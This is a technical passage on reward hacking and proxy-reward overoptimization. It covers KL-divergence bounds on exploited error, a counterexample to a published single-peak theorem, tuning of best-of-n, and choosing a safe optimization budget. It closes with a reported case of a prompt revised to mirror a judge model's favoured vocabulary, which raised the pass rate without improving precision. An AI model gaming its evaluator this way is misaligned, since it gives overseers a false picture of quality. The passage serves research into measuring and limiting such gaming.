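If the true reward always rose to a single peak and then fell, one could stop optimizing at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a related theorem for families of policies with one parameter, such as $n$ in best-of-n, where increasing the parameter always shifts probability toward higher proxy scores. Under a further condition on how the density changes with the parameter, they claim that the mean of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. That would leave four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise (which they call "reward grokking"), and steady decline.

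The theorem is false as stated. Rank outputs by proxy score from 0 to 1. Let the true reward be 1 for ranks between 0.7 and 0.9 and for ranks above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The mean true reward of best-of-n is then

$$0.9^n-0.7^n+1-0.999^n.$$

It is 0.20 for $n=1$, 0.42 for $n=4$, 0.05 for $n=50$ and 0.99 for $n=5{,}000$, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The proof relies on a theorem of Samuel Karlin that limits how often an average can change sign as the parameter varies. The theorem applies to averages of a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with the parameter.

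A weaker version holds for best-of-n and for the tilted policy. Suppose that the average true reward at each proxy score first rises and then falls as the score increases. It then crosses any given level at most twice. By Karlin's theorem, the policy's mean true reward also crosses any level at most twice as $n$ or $\lambda$ grows, so it has only one peak. A reward model satisfies the rise-then-fall condition if its overrated outputs form a single region at the top of its range, but may not if it has several separate flaws.

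*HedgeTune*, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, searches for the parameter at which the true reward stops rising. It relies on the true reward having a single peak, and if there are several, it may find the wrong one. For soft best-of-n, which picks among the draws with exponential weights, the true reward stops rising where its covariance with the proxy rank is zero, as in the formula above. The algorithm also needs a sample of true rewards, which might come from a more expensive reward model.

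In their first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt, and a second Pythia model scored them. They defined the true reward to equal the score except among the top-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-n got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at around 50 samples or more.

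In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then collapsed, and tuning the parameter avoided the collapse. In others the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, and the best choice was to leave the reference policy unchanged.

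### Distance and the error at that distance

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing a language model: training its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompt. In Proposition 1, Wahi assumes that some increasing function $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap between proxy and true reward for every policy at a given KL divergence. A method whose policies stay within divergence $D$ then has a gap of at most $\varepsilon(D)$. For errors with a known range, he bounds the rise in the gap with the earlier range formula, which follows from Pinsker's inequality. The curve $a(K)$ is the smallest such bound for a given error if any policy is allowed.

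He also shows that a method that moves farther from the reference policy isn't necessarily more exploitable. Suppose the reference gives three outputs equal probability, and only the second has an error, of size 1. A policy that assigns them probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.280 nats from the reference and has a mean error of 0.15, although a KL budget of that size permits 0.70. A policy that assigns 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267 is only 0.013 nats away, but its mean error is 0.40, and the permitted maximum at that distance is 0.41.

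Wahi illustrates the comparison with an exact calculation on five outputs rather than an experiment on language models. In one version, the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs with a combined probability of 4%. The tilted policy raises the true reward from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67, but the reward falls to 0.40 by $\lambda=20$. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68 and then approaches 0.10. We can calculate from his numbers that the tilted policy exploits 0.13 of the permitted error of 0.35 (36%) at its peak, where the KL divergence is 1.15 nats, and 0.53 of 0.61 (87%) at $\lambda=20$, where it is 2.66 nats. In a second version, the proxy overrates the most common output, and the true reward falls from the start.

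### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One might object that $a(K)$ describes a policy nobody would train. In the Gaussian example, $a(K)$ is more than twice the error of a policy that perfectly optimizes the proxy, so a developer who guards against that much error would give up true reward unnecessarily.

The exploited error of 0.89 in that example is a prediction for a perfect optimizer, but real training isn't perfect. Suppose that a trained policy uses 2 nats and raises the score by 4, which is 89% of the largest possible gain of 4.47. The rate function $v^2/8+x^2/2$ then allows any exploited error from 0 to 1.6. The rest of the gain, between 2.4 and 4, is true reward. So an imperfect optimizer can have nearly twice the error of a perfect one, at a lower score. Only the limit of 2 on the error holds however the training went, and it needs no assumption about $V$.

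A policy doesn't always need a very large KL budget to get near the limit. For exponential error and Gaussian value, the proxy optimizer exploits 95% of the permitted error at 7.1 nats. In the example with the trick, the share rises from 83% at the peak to 99% at 2.09 nats. The worst case is a good estimate of the exploited error when the error has a longer tail than the value and the budget is large.

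Lower bounds on exploited error exist too. Mroueh derives an inequality for the true reward of the policy that optimizes the proxy, and rearranging it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[X]\;\ge\;\frac{\Lambda(\lambda,\lambda)-\Lambda(\lambda,0)}{\lambda}.$$

The inequality holds because $\Lambda(\lambda,t)$ is convex in $t$. The left side is its slope at $t=\lambda$, and the right side is its average slope between 0 and $\lambda$. In the Gaussian example the lower bound is 0.45, half the true figure. Mroueh then assumes that the right side is at least a constant $\delta$ times the KL divergence of the policy that optimizes $V$ directly, and uses this to explain why the true reward eventually declines. For independent Gaussian errors, no single $\delta$ satisfies this assumption at every $\lambda$, which is consistent with the true reward never declining in that case.

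Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, bound the true reward directly. They need only its correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. If both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 there, their Theorem 1 gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V]\;\ge\;r\,\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)-\mathbb{E}_Q[U]^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, the mean under $P$ of $(Q/P-1)^2$. The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy predicts, and the second is the most that the unpredicted part can subtract. In the Gaussian example, $r$ is 0.89, and the bound guarantees that the perfect proxy optimizer improves the true reward for budgets up to 1.33 nats. At 2 nats, the chi-squared divergence is 53.6 and the bound is negative, even though the true reward has risen by 1.79 standard deviations.

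### Choosing a budget from a tolerated error

If a developer can tolerate a mean error of $a$, the largest safe budget is $K=I(a)$. By Kullback's inequality, no policy with a smaller divergence can have a mean error of $a$ or more.

The calculation requires the upper tail of $X$ under the reference policy, or an upper bound on its cumulant generating function. The variance alone isn't enough. For errors scaled to variance 1 and a tolerated mean of 1, the budget is 0.5 nats if the error is Gaussian, 0.31 if it is exponential, and 0.083 if it is the rare flaw with probability 0.001. If the developer knows the variance and a maximum error, Bennett's bound gives a budget that is safe for every error with that variance and maximum. In the same example, a maximum of 1,000 gives a budget of only 0.006 nats. Without a known maximum, no positive budget is safe for every error with that variance.

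Suppose that the true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and 1, so that no error exceeds 1. The developer has experts examine 1,000 randomly chosen outputs of the reference policy, and they find none that the reward model overrates. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of outputs are overrated. In the worst case consistent with this, 0.3% of outputs have an error of 1. To keep the mean error below 0.1, the policy must not produce them more than 10% of the time, so the budget is

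$$0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.003}+0.9\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.997}\;\approx\;0.26\ \text{nats}.$$

Pinsker's inequality would allow a budget of only 0.019 nats. Examining ten times as many outputs, again without finding an overrated one, raises the budget to 0.49 nats. Each tenfold increase adds about 0.23 nats because the budget grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. Justifying the 6 or 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used in training would therefore take a very large number of samples with no overrated outputs.

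Designing for the worst case also reduces the gain in true reward. In the Gaussian example with standard deviations 2 and 1, tolerating an error of 0.5 allows a budget of 0.125 nats, with which a perfect proxy optimizer gains 0.89 in true reward. If the developer could be sure that the policy was such an optimizer, the same tolerance would allow 0.625 nats and a gain of 2. The second budget is five times the first, and this factor is the reciprocal of the squared correlation between the error and the proxy.

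A developer can also cap the proxy reward, which gives the error $X$ a known maximum if the true reward has a minimum. Kwa and colleagues warn that the cap can introduce a new error when large rewards are real. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

The budget has to limit the divergence between output distributions, whatever the method of optimization. Wahi notes that a cap on the length of prompt edits doesn't do this, since a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially. He describes a production system whose prompt was revised to adopt the vocabulary a judge model favoured. The revision raised the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but didn't change the system's precision at identifying defects.
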